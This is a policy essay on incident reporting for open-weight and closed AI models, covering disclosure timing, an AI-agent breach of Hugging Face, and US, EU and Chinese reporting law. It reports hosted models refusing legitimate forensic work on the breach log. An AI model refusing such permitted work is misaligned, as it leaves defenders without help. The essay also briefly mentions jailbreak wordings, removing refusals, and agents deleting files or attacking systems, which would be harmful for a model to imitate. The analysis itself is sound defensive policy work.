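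Closed models compare less favourably when the fault comes from an update. The faulty GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT users within two days, and OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A downloaded model changes only when its owner installs something, so a bad update would spread more slowly, and the owner could go back to the old file. OpenAI also had a good earlier version to restore, but if a closed model has had a fault since its launch, the provider must filter, retrain or withdraw it.

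### What a report on an open-weight model can achieve

Reporting an incident with an open-weight model can be useful even though nobody can repair every copy, because repairing the model is not the only useful response. When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its account of the July 2026 breach, it did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was closed or open-weight. But it had already fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing that let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its alerts. Another platform with similar weaknesses could use a report of the attack to make similar changes.

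Warnings to hosts can also prevent a good deal of harm. In the earlier invented example, an open-weight model caused 100 harmful events a year, 75 on hosts' servers and 25 on private machines. Suppose its developer learns of the fault and publishes a corrected version. If the hosts responsible for two-thirds of the hosted events install it, along with one in five private owners, there are 55 fewer events a year, 50 hosted and 5 private. A closed provider might prevent nearly all 100, so the report does less good for the open-weight model, but it still prevents more than half of the events.

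This estimate applies to faults that people want to fix. Someone misusing a private copy won't install a safer version, so for deliberate misuse the reduction would come almost entirely from hosts. Deployers can protect themselves without new weights, for example by removing an agent's permission to delete files or requiring a person to approve each deletion.

A developer can also use a report to change its next release. If people are using a model to learn about biological weapons, the developer can filter that subject out of the next model's training data. Casper and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and others in which filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of the subject and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that its own filtering made little difference when applied to gpt-oss. Even if filtering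 works, the old model remains available, so the benefit grows only as users move to the new one.

Reporting an incident can't remove an open-weight model's files from someone who intends to misuse them, or stop that person from uploading them again under another name. It also can't show when the last faulty copy has gone out of use. The scheme's operator can mark a closed model's flaw as fixed once the provider has shown that the repair works. For an open-weight model, the operator should keep the record open for as long as people are likely to use the affected version, and resend the warning when a new host starts to offer it.

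### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report a vulnerability privately to whoever can fix it and hold back the details until a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. The delay gives users time to protect themselves, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to act.

Some disclosure rules delay publication until every user has the fix. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting models adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, asks researchers to report weaknesses in its detection method privately and encourages them to publish once all current users have the patch. That is workable for a tool used by a few known organisations. Nobody can list the current users of a popular open-weight model, so under this rule the details would stay secret indefinitely.

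A fixed deadline avoids this problem but leaves some users unprotected when the details come out. Commey's model can be adapted to estimate how many. Commey examines a policy of giving selected defenders a powerful model before its public release, and notes that the problem has the same structure as choosing how long to delay publishing a software flaw. For a flaw, the chance that a given user installs the fix before attackers discover the flaw independently and before the details become public is:

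P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which users install the fix, λ is the rate at which attackers discover the flaw, and τ is the length of the embargo. In the invented figures below, attackers take a year on average to discover the flaw, so λ is 1 per year.

| Average time to install the fix | Embargo | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|
| One week (closed provider) | 90 days | 98% |
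| Six months (owners of downloaded copies) | 90 days | 35% |
| Six months | One year | 63% |
| Two months | 90 days | 70% |

A longer embargo helps owners who are slow to install a fix, but only up to a point. If they take six months on average, even an endless embargo protects at most 67% of them, because attackers discover the flaw before the rest install the fix. Persuading owners to install the fix within two months does more good than extending the embargo to a year. A scheme should therefore put more effort into reaching hosts and owners than into negotiating longer embargoes.

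The formula assumes that attackers' chance of finding the flaw stays constant. Publishing corrected weights may raise that chance, because anyone can compare how the old and new versions behave. A closed provider, by contrast, can often install a filter without telling anyone why.

### How maintainers respond to reported flaws

There is little evidence on how quickly people install corrected models. The closest evidence is about software used with models. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examines servers that connect AI agents to tools such as databases and command lines. Padilla tested 414 of these servers over the internet in July 2026 and issued 68 security advisories, giving maintainers 90 days before the details became public.

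When Padilla wrote up the results, 19 advisories were public and 49 were still under embargo. Padilla published each advisory when the maintainer acknowledged it or when the embargo ran out, so a public advisory does not necessarily mean the flaw was fixed. Some maintainers released a patch within 24 hours and others did not respond for weeks. A few had abandoned projects that were still running on the internet. Padilla had not yet calculated full response rates.

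Most of the maintainers were individual developers, and many had no security contact. When a project had no private reporting channel, Padilla raised the problem on its issue tracker, the page where users report bugs. The servers were also hard to track. Of 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Padilla says a server may vanish before its owner receives a warning, or reappear at a new address with the same flaw, so a disappearance doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

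These results probably apply more to people who modify models than to large open-weight developers. OpenAI and Moonshot have staff who can answer a report, but someone who uploads an altered model as a hobby may be as hard to reach as the owner of an abandoned server. Closed vendors can be hard to contact too. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% of the 264 vendors had no channel for reporting flaws. A researcher might therefore find it easier to warn a major open-weight developer than a small company with a closed product.

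AI tools could make slow responses more common. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) observes that a model can produce candidate flaws quickly, while maintainers still have to reconstruct the conditions and decide whether each flaw is exploitable. It also cites research showing the need to measure separately whether recipients receive a report, acknowledge it, accept it and fix the flaw. For open-weight models, a scheme would also need to track how many hosts and owners had installed the fix. Otherwise it might count a corrected file that hardly anyone had downloaded as a success.

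### One flaw in two models

If a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets past the refusals of both a closed model and an open-weight one, they would probably have to tell each developer separately at present. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when their models could plausibly share a flaw.

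Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system in which organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Hosts could subscribe in the same way. The US government has started a similar clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI helps to find. Commey reports that Gold Eagle, announced in July 2026, has begun to collect and prioritise findings for defenders in government and critical infrastructure, but that the announcement includes no figures on how quickly fixes follow.

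An operator could handle the flaw in four steps:

| When | Who receives information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| On confirming the flaw | Both developers, on the same day | Full details, the versions tested and the researcher's plans to publish |
| Within a few days | Main hosts of the open-weight model, and developers of similar models | A test for the flaw and, if possible, a filter |
| Once those filters are running, or after two weeks at most | Deployers and the public | The affected versions, the general risk and how to reduce it |
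| At an agreed deadline | Researchers and the public | Enough detail to study the flaw, without a working method if it could cause severe harm |

Both developers learn of the flaw at the same time, but the closed provider should install its fix first because it can do so quietly. If the open-weight developer published new weights first, attackers might work out the flaw and try it on the closed model. Waiting leaves people who run downloaded copies exposed for a few more days. A two-week limit on the wait (the figure is illustrative) stops a slow closed provider from delaying the warning to these users any longer.

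The operator should not release full details as soon as the closed provider has finished, because many copies of the open-weight model will still be vulnerable. Releasing them then would be reasonable only if the flaw were limited to the closed model. Secrecy protects deployers such as a shop whose public chatbot runs on the open-weight model, because the shop's customers can send it messages but can't change its weights. The shop needs the filter more urgently than an explanation of the flaw. Secrecy doesn't protect the copies from their own owners, who can train the refusals away without any special wording.

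The timetable also depends on what the researcher has already made public. Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the systems they surveyed, Google's and that of CERT, a coordination centre for software flaws, include a question about this. If the wording is already circulating on social media, the operator should warn everyone at once. It should do the same for an ordinary fault, such as a model that deletes records when tidying files, because no attacker is waiting to exploit it and secrecy would prolong the harm.

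Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. Their system reduces the risk by not storing reports by default, but an operator has to keep records to follow an open-weight flaw for months or years. It therefore needs secure storage and rules on who may see the records (see "How an even-handed scheme would be run"). Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the problem of flaws that pass from one model to another through further training. Until a scheme can trace those flaws, its warnings may reach hosts of the original model but miss hosts of versions derived from it.

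### GLM 5.2 in the Hugging Face investigation

Open-weight models can also help people investigate incidents. To find out what the agent had done during the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models through their providers' APIs, but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

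Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers. AI agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's systems.

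Accounts differ on how much GLM 5.2 contributed. Hugging Face's disclosure credits it with the forensic analysis. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC the team had been able to contain the attack very quickly using the model. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face used open-source models for both containment and analysis, but does not describe what the models did.

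The case is good evidence that a capable model under the defender's control can be useful when hosted models refuse to help, but weak evidence of how often that happens. Commey points out that nobody has run a matched comparison or measured the refusal rate, the time needed to obtain an exception, or GLM 5.2's own contribution. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to respond this way because it specialises in open-weight models and has staff who know how to run them. A small hospital might have been unable to do the same.

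The case also gives little evidence of whether open-weight developers would contribute to an incident-sharing scheme. Hugging Face used a file that Z.AI had already published, and its disclosure mentions no help from Z.AI. The case better supports including hosts, since Hugging Face is a host and did the investigation itself.

Investigators can be given a usable model without its weights being published. After the breach, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Commey suggests that providers could set up an emergency mode for identified investigators, with permission tied to a particular case, isolated workspaces and a later review of how they used it. Commey also suggests a vetted model that an organisation runs privately, whether or not its weights are public. Hugging Face recommended having such a model ready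 before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The operator of an incident-sharing scheme could have the same problem as Hugging Face, because the reports it receives may contain attack commands and stolen credentials. The operator would need either a model it can run on its own servers or an agreement with a closed provider that covers refusals and confidentiality.

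## Which developers must report, and what it costs them

Hugging Face published its account of the July 2026 breach voluntarily. It hosts models, and California's SB 53 binds only the developers of frontier models. The incidents reported to a scheme therefore depend on whom the law covers, as well as on who notices them.

Legislators mostly use four tests to decide whom to cover: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, whether a company offers a service to the public, and whether it has placed a model on the market. The EU AI Act also has a special rule for open release. The American and Chinese tests apply whether or not a model is openly released, but they still affect open-weight and closed developers differently.

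### Training compute and revenue

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a line ten times lower. Researchers commonly estimate the figure for a language model as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

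Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model that Cursor built on, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

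A test based on training computing power applies the same way whether or not a model's weights are public, but it favours developers who train efficiently. If an open-weight developer matches a closed rival with a tenth of the computing power, the law may cover only the rival. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a "large frontier developer" faces civil penalties for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require only large developers to report, and SB 315 also requires outside audits.

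A revenue test tends to favour open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away usually earns less from it. But Meta and Google exceed the $500 million threshold however they release a model, because their other businesses bring in far more than that.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace these state tests. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

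The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending brings in companies that invest heavily but earn little, whether their models are open-weight or closed.

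All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large frontier developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The table applies these tests to four invented developers, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

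| Developer | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Incident reports under SB 53 | Incident reports under the RAISE Act | Tier in the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed start-up | $900 million | $4 billion | Yes, with penalties | Yes | Large |
| Open-weight start-up | $60 million | $3 billion | Yes, without penalties | No | Large |
| Technology giant that publishes weights | $150 billion | $100 billion | Yes, with penalties | Yes | Very large |
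| Non-profit that publishes weights | $100 million | $300 million | Yes, without penalties | No | Lowest |

The two start-ups have trained equally large models, but only the one with the closed model would have to report to New York. The FRONTIER Act would put both in the same tier.

Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill ties coverage to AI spending, so it focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups. This is true of the requirements for published safety frameworks and annual audits, which begin at the large tier, but a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would still have to report incidents.

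The bill's definitions make no exception for open weights. "Deploying" a model includes letting others modify or copy it. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a developer to publish a new transparency report. A company that moved a model from its API to a public download would therefore have to publish a new report.

The bill is changing and may not pass in this form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. The July version would have overridden the reporting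 rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

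Hashim and colleagues describe two stricter alternatives. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The evaluators could examine a model before release, whether its weights would be open or closed. Liability would burden open-weight developers more if it also covered models that other people had altered.

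### China's service test

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activity, it must restrict that customer, keep records and report. These duties mostly concern content and misuse, so they may not cover a model accidentally deleting a company's files.

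When Moonshot sells public access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in China, it has these duties as a service provider. If another Chinese company downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them, that company becomes the provider for its own users. The rules would not cover a hospital that uses the same weights only internally.

The test assigns the reporting duty to a company that can see what happens on its service. But the Measures don't require the chatbot company to tell Moonshot about the incident, so Moonshot could remain unaware of a fault in its weights. SB 53 has the opposite weakness because it leaves out the company running the service.

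### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act covers a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the EU market. The Act's recitals, the preamble that explains its articles, mention both direct downloads and APIs as ways to do this. Publishing weights therefore brings a model under the Act, as selling access does.

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must:

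1. keep technical documentation for the authorities;
2. give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there under Article 54. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including safety evaluations, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

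The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

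The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this condition strictly, so an open-weight model does not automatically count as open-source under the Act. A licence fails if it limits the model to research, requires a separate commercial licence for some uses, or restricts use above a certain number of users. Charging for the model can also disqualify a provider. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence would probably fail because it requires a separate agreement for large commercial sellers.

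The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. According to the recitals, developers of transparent, openly licensed models must still meet the duties that address such risk. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model's design from its weights, which makes some documentation less necessary, but authorities can't learn from the weights that somebody has used the model in a cyberattack. The recitals also note that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, so regulators need to hear about these models early.

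The exemption therefore does not remove any incident-reporting duty. Article 55 imposes no such duty on developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk, whether the models are open or closed, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. High-risk products, such as hiring software, have separate reporting rules that apply even if their code is open-source. The EU exemption is not a precedent for excusing open-weight developers from incident reports, because it covers other paperwork.

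### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Act's recitals limit the modifier's duties to the modification itself, which the modifier can meet, for example, by adding to the existing documentation. If the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds that threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties for the altered model, including incident reporting.

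If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Cursor, for example, would have to compare the computing power it used to train Composer 2 with what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

The American wording is less clear. SB 53 counts the computing power used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model, and the July FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. If those who modify another developer's model must count the original training, anyone who slightly fine-tunes a frontier model might become a frontier developer. If they count only their own work, a company could alter a frontier model extensively and remain outside the law.

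Under a simpler draft statute by the policy analyst Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially changes its weights is the developer of the result. For example, if three people substantially change the weights of an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, they are the developers of the new model.

| Modifier | Operations used | US wording, counting the original training | US wording, counting only the modifier's work | EU guidelines | Ball's draft |
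|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who removes the refusals | 10¹⁹ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up that adapts the model for lawyers | 3 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Company that retrains it extensively | 5 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A hobbyist who alters an open-weight model may create the most dangerous version despite using the least computing power, since removing refusals takes little training. Lowering the EU's computing threshold enough to cover such hobbyists would also cover thousands of people who make harmless changes. A law could instead cover changes that remove safeguards from a highly capable model. Whether a change does this is harder to check than how much computing power it used, and the people who make such changes would often be anonymous. If the duty to report fell on the platform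 that distributes the altered copy, the authorities could at least find the company.

Developers can also use a licence to keep a model out of a market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give people or companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. A small software company could then take on duties written for the original developer without having that developer's training records.

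### The argument that equal duties cost more

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (*Science*, 2024) that rules can hurt open developers without mentioning them. One of their examples was liability for downstream harm, because open developers cannot supervise the people who use their models as closed providers can. Another was a duty to watermark a model's output, because people who run the weights themselves can remove the mark.

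Their examples did not concern incident reporting, but the AI Alliance's objection to the draft RAISE Act did. The later memo on New York's law allows for gaps in a developer's knowledge, which answers much of that objection.

American legislators have also dropped the duty that would have been hardest on open-weight developers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS, this requirement covered copies and some modified versions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. The argument against equal duties for open-weight and closed developers was much stronger when those duties included shutting down copies on other people's computers.

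The campaign of summer 2026 had a different aim. According to MacCarthy, Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association successfully defended open models after administration officials suggested that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones through distillation. He thinks the campaign then went too far by helping to exempt all open-weight models from the government's safety reviews.

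Its best-known document is the open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July, which now has more than 200 signatories. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), even Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic replied three days after the letter. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and its warnings about cyberattacks and biological attacks.

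The letter never mentions incident reporting or compares the cost of complying with it. Some of its arguments support reporting. It asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and demonstrating harms requires some record of them. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, which is a good reason to require reports from their providers.

The signatories have varied interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run models themselves. Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten rent out computing for running models, so a reporting duty on hosts would affect them directly. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group. They all agree that the US should not restrict open weights, but we can infer little from that about which of them could afford to report incidents.

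### Size and openness

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible, but it applies equally to a small company with a closed model.

Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA expects a federal override of state AI laws to save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate doesn't help determine what it costs a developer to investigate and report an incident.

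A hypothetical example can separate the effects of a developer's size and its openness. Suppose that legal advice, secure records and on-call staff cost every developer $1 million a year, whatever its size. A closed provider spends another $500,000 searching its logs and investigating what it finds. An open-weight developer spends another $2 million if the law makes it search hosts, forums and modified copies of its model for incidents, but only $100,000 if it has to report the incidents it learns about.

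| Developer | Annual budget | Closed model | Open-weight model, with a duty to search | Open-weight model, known incidents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $50 billion | 0.003% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 3% | 6% | 2.2% |
| Non-profit | $10 million | 15% | 30% | 11% |

Each figure is the share of the developer's budget spent on reporting. The duty to search doubles that share for all three developers if their models are open-weight, but size makes a much larger difference. The non-profit with a closed model spends a share 2,500 times as large as the large company with an open-weight one. A large company would receive more reports than the example assumes, though probably not enough to close that gap.

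A duty to report only known incidents is a lighter burden for open-weight developers than for closed-model developers. The claim that identical duties always burden open-weight developers more is therefore too broad. It is true of duties to monitor, control or recall a model, but not of many duties to report what the developer already knows.

For a large company, cost is a weak objection to reporting. Meta and OpenAI have staff who handle incidents with their closed products and could also handle reports about their open-weight models. But requiring logs from private computers would be as unreasonable for Meta as for a hobbyist.

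Start-ups have the best case for lighter paperwork. MacCarthy names Reflection AI as an American start-up with open models, and such a company may have to hire its first compliance lawyer while trying to release a product. A short first report and help from the scheme's operator would reduce this fixed cost. A closed start-up of the same size should get the same help, because the cost doesn't depend on whether a company publishes its weights.

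Compute thresholds already exclude most non-profits. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, has 20 billion parameters and took roughly 6 × 10²² operations to train, by the same formula. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold and below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Reporting would become a serious burden for non-profits only if a law covered smaller models, as Matias and Zhang recommend. Such a law would need much simpler duties for those models' publishers.

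### Would an exemption encourage open release?

The reply to the burden argument is that an exemption rewards developers for publishing weights to avoid scrutiny. The strength of this incentive depends on what the developer would avoid. In the example above, the closed start-up spends $1.5 million a year on reporting. If it published its weights, other hosts began selling the same model, and it lost 10% of its $20 million in API sales as a result, it would lose $2 million to save at most $1.5 million.

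A safety review before release is a greater burden than incident reporting, since it could delay a product by months or stop it altogether. MacCarthy's objection concerns such reviews, and it is more persuasive against them than against incident reports alone. To qualify for the EU's exemption, a developer has to give up licence restrictions that might earn it money. The American exclusion from safety reviews, as MacCarthy describes it, does not require this.

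MacCarthy gives no example of a developer that published weights to escape a review. His main example, Meta's plan for Muse Spark 1.2, shows only what the exclusion would permit. The exclusion became public only in August 2026, so companies have had little time to respond. A sudden move to open release among developers just above a threshold would suggest avoidance, but companies also publish weights to attract customers and undercut rivals. Internal documents would be better evidence of motive.

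Regulation has influenced a release in the other direction. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment. This shows that developers respond to rules, though Meta's response was to keep a model out of one market, not to open a closed model.

The July FRONTIER Act would remove any incentive to publish weights to avoid reporting, because it would hold open-weight developers to the same reporting duty as closed ones and treat publication as a reason for a new assessment. A scheme could combine this with a rule that nobody has to report what they could not reasonably know. Publishing weights would then not reduce a developer's formal reporting duty.

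### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts commercial and open-source software into one reporting system but gives them different duties. It covers products with digital elements, such as routers, apps and operating systems. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other rules from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that someone is actively exploiting it, and must also report severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports go through a single platform to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

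The Act gives lighter duties to an "open-source software steward", an organisation that provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A foundation that maintains a widely used web server is a typical case. Article 24 changes the duties in several ways:

| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Must report those in its products | Must report to the extent that it is involved in development |
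| Severe incidents | Must report those affecting its products' security | Must report those affecting the systems it provides for development |
| Security policy | Must meet the Act's full product requirements | Must have a documented policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities |
| Fines | Yes | None |

The steward's duty covers only what it does and the systems it runs. A company that sells a product containing the foundation's web server is a manufacturer and has to report for that product. The Act divides responsibility by commercial role, so a company can't become a steward merely by publishing the code of something it sells.

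Small and very small manufacturers face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, whether or not their software is open-source. Treating size separately from openness is a sensible model for AI, because a start-up's shortage of staff and an open-weight developer's lack of logs call for different adjustments.

An AI scheme could treat a non-profit that publishes weights as a steward, which would report faults it knows about and incidents on its own systems. A company that sells a service built on the weights would have a fuller reporting duty. Moonshot would be a poor candidate for the lighter role when it sells access to its own model, and so would Meta if it built a product on its published weights.

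The Act's rules on components would also help with the Composer 2 problem. Article 13 requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to tell whoever makes or maintains it. If AI law had a similar duty, Cursor would have to tell Moonshot about a flaw it traced to Kimi K2.5. Closed developers would benefit too, since they build on open components. This part of the Act does not apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well companies will comply.

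The reporting rules were only twelve weeks old in early December 2026, too new to judge whether stewards report reliably without the threat of fines. The comparison is also limited because the Act concerns security, and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may have no vulnerability to exploit. A steward must be an organisation, so the term excludes individuals who upload altered models.

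## How an even-handed scheme would be run

Even after a law or agreement has settled who must report, the scheme's operator makes many decisions that can favour developers of either closed or open-weight models. Open favouritism is less likely than a rule that applies to everyone but suits one side better, as in the third column below.

| Decision | Even-handed requirement | Rule that only looks neutral | Who gains from that rule |
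|---|---|---|---|
| Membership and fees | Anyone who can supply or use reports may join, and fees rise with revenue | Members must run a frontier AI service | Closed developers |
| Governing body | Neither kind of developer can pass or block a decision alone | Members get votes in proportion to the reports they submit | Closed developers |
| Raw reports | Only the operator's staff and people who must act on a report can read it | Every member can read every report | Open-weight developers |
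| Anonymity | Outsiders are equally likely to identify either kind of model | The operator deletes company and product names | Closed developers |
| Severity | Graders estimate harm that they cannot count | Severity depends on the number of confirmed victims | Open-weight developers |
| Published figures | Counts appear beside estimates of use and detection | The operator publishes a total for each model | Open-weight developers |

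A developer that publishes weights and leaves hosting to others runs no service, so the membership rule in the table would exclude it. A flat fee is also a barrier, though a smaller one. A $500,000 fee is 0.001% of a $50 billion budget, but 1% of a start-up's $50 million budget and 5% of a non-profit's $10 million budget.

Allocating votes by number of reports would give closed developers control because they detect more incidents. In the earlier invented example, a closed model produced 48 reports and an equally harmful open-weight model produced 8, so the closed developer would hold 86% of the votes. A nine-seat board could instead have three members from closed developers, three from open-weight developers and hosts, and three independents, with five votes needed for a decision. Companies such as Google and OpenAI publish some weights but sell mostly closed models, so they should count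 as closed developers.

Letting every member read every report could put closed-model providers at a disadvantage. A report on a closed model may reveal its system prompt, its filter settings and how its provider monitors customers, and competitors would value that information. Much of the equivalent information about an open-weight model is already public.

Severity ratings have the opposite problem from voting. In the earlier example of 500 employers using one biased hiring model, a grader who counts confirmed victims would record one large incident if the employers all used the provider's API, but 500 minor ones if each ran a downloaded copy. An operator could test whether the label "open-weight" or "closed" affects its graders by giving them the same reports twice, once with each label, and comparing the average ratings.

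Raw counts are misleading for the reasons given under "Who can detect and report an incident". The operator should also publish, for each kind of model, how long it takes to answer a report, how often it names the model, and how often an appeal changes a severity rating. Outsiders could then check whether it treats both kinds alike.

### How NASA runs aviation's reporting system

The best-known model for this kind of operator is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, started a reporting programme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the system.

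A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and, if they see an urgent hazard, alert whoever can correct it. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then detach the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamp it with the date and return it as proof of filing. Before adding the report to a public database, they remove or blur dates, times and other details that could identify the reporter. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

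The immunity is narrower than people often assume. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the pilot can use the returned slip to avoid a fine or suspension, provided that:

- the pilot filed the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

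The FAA can still record the violation.

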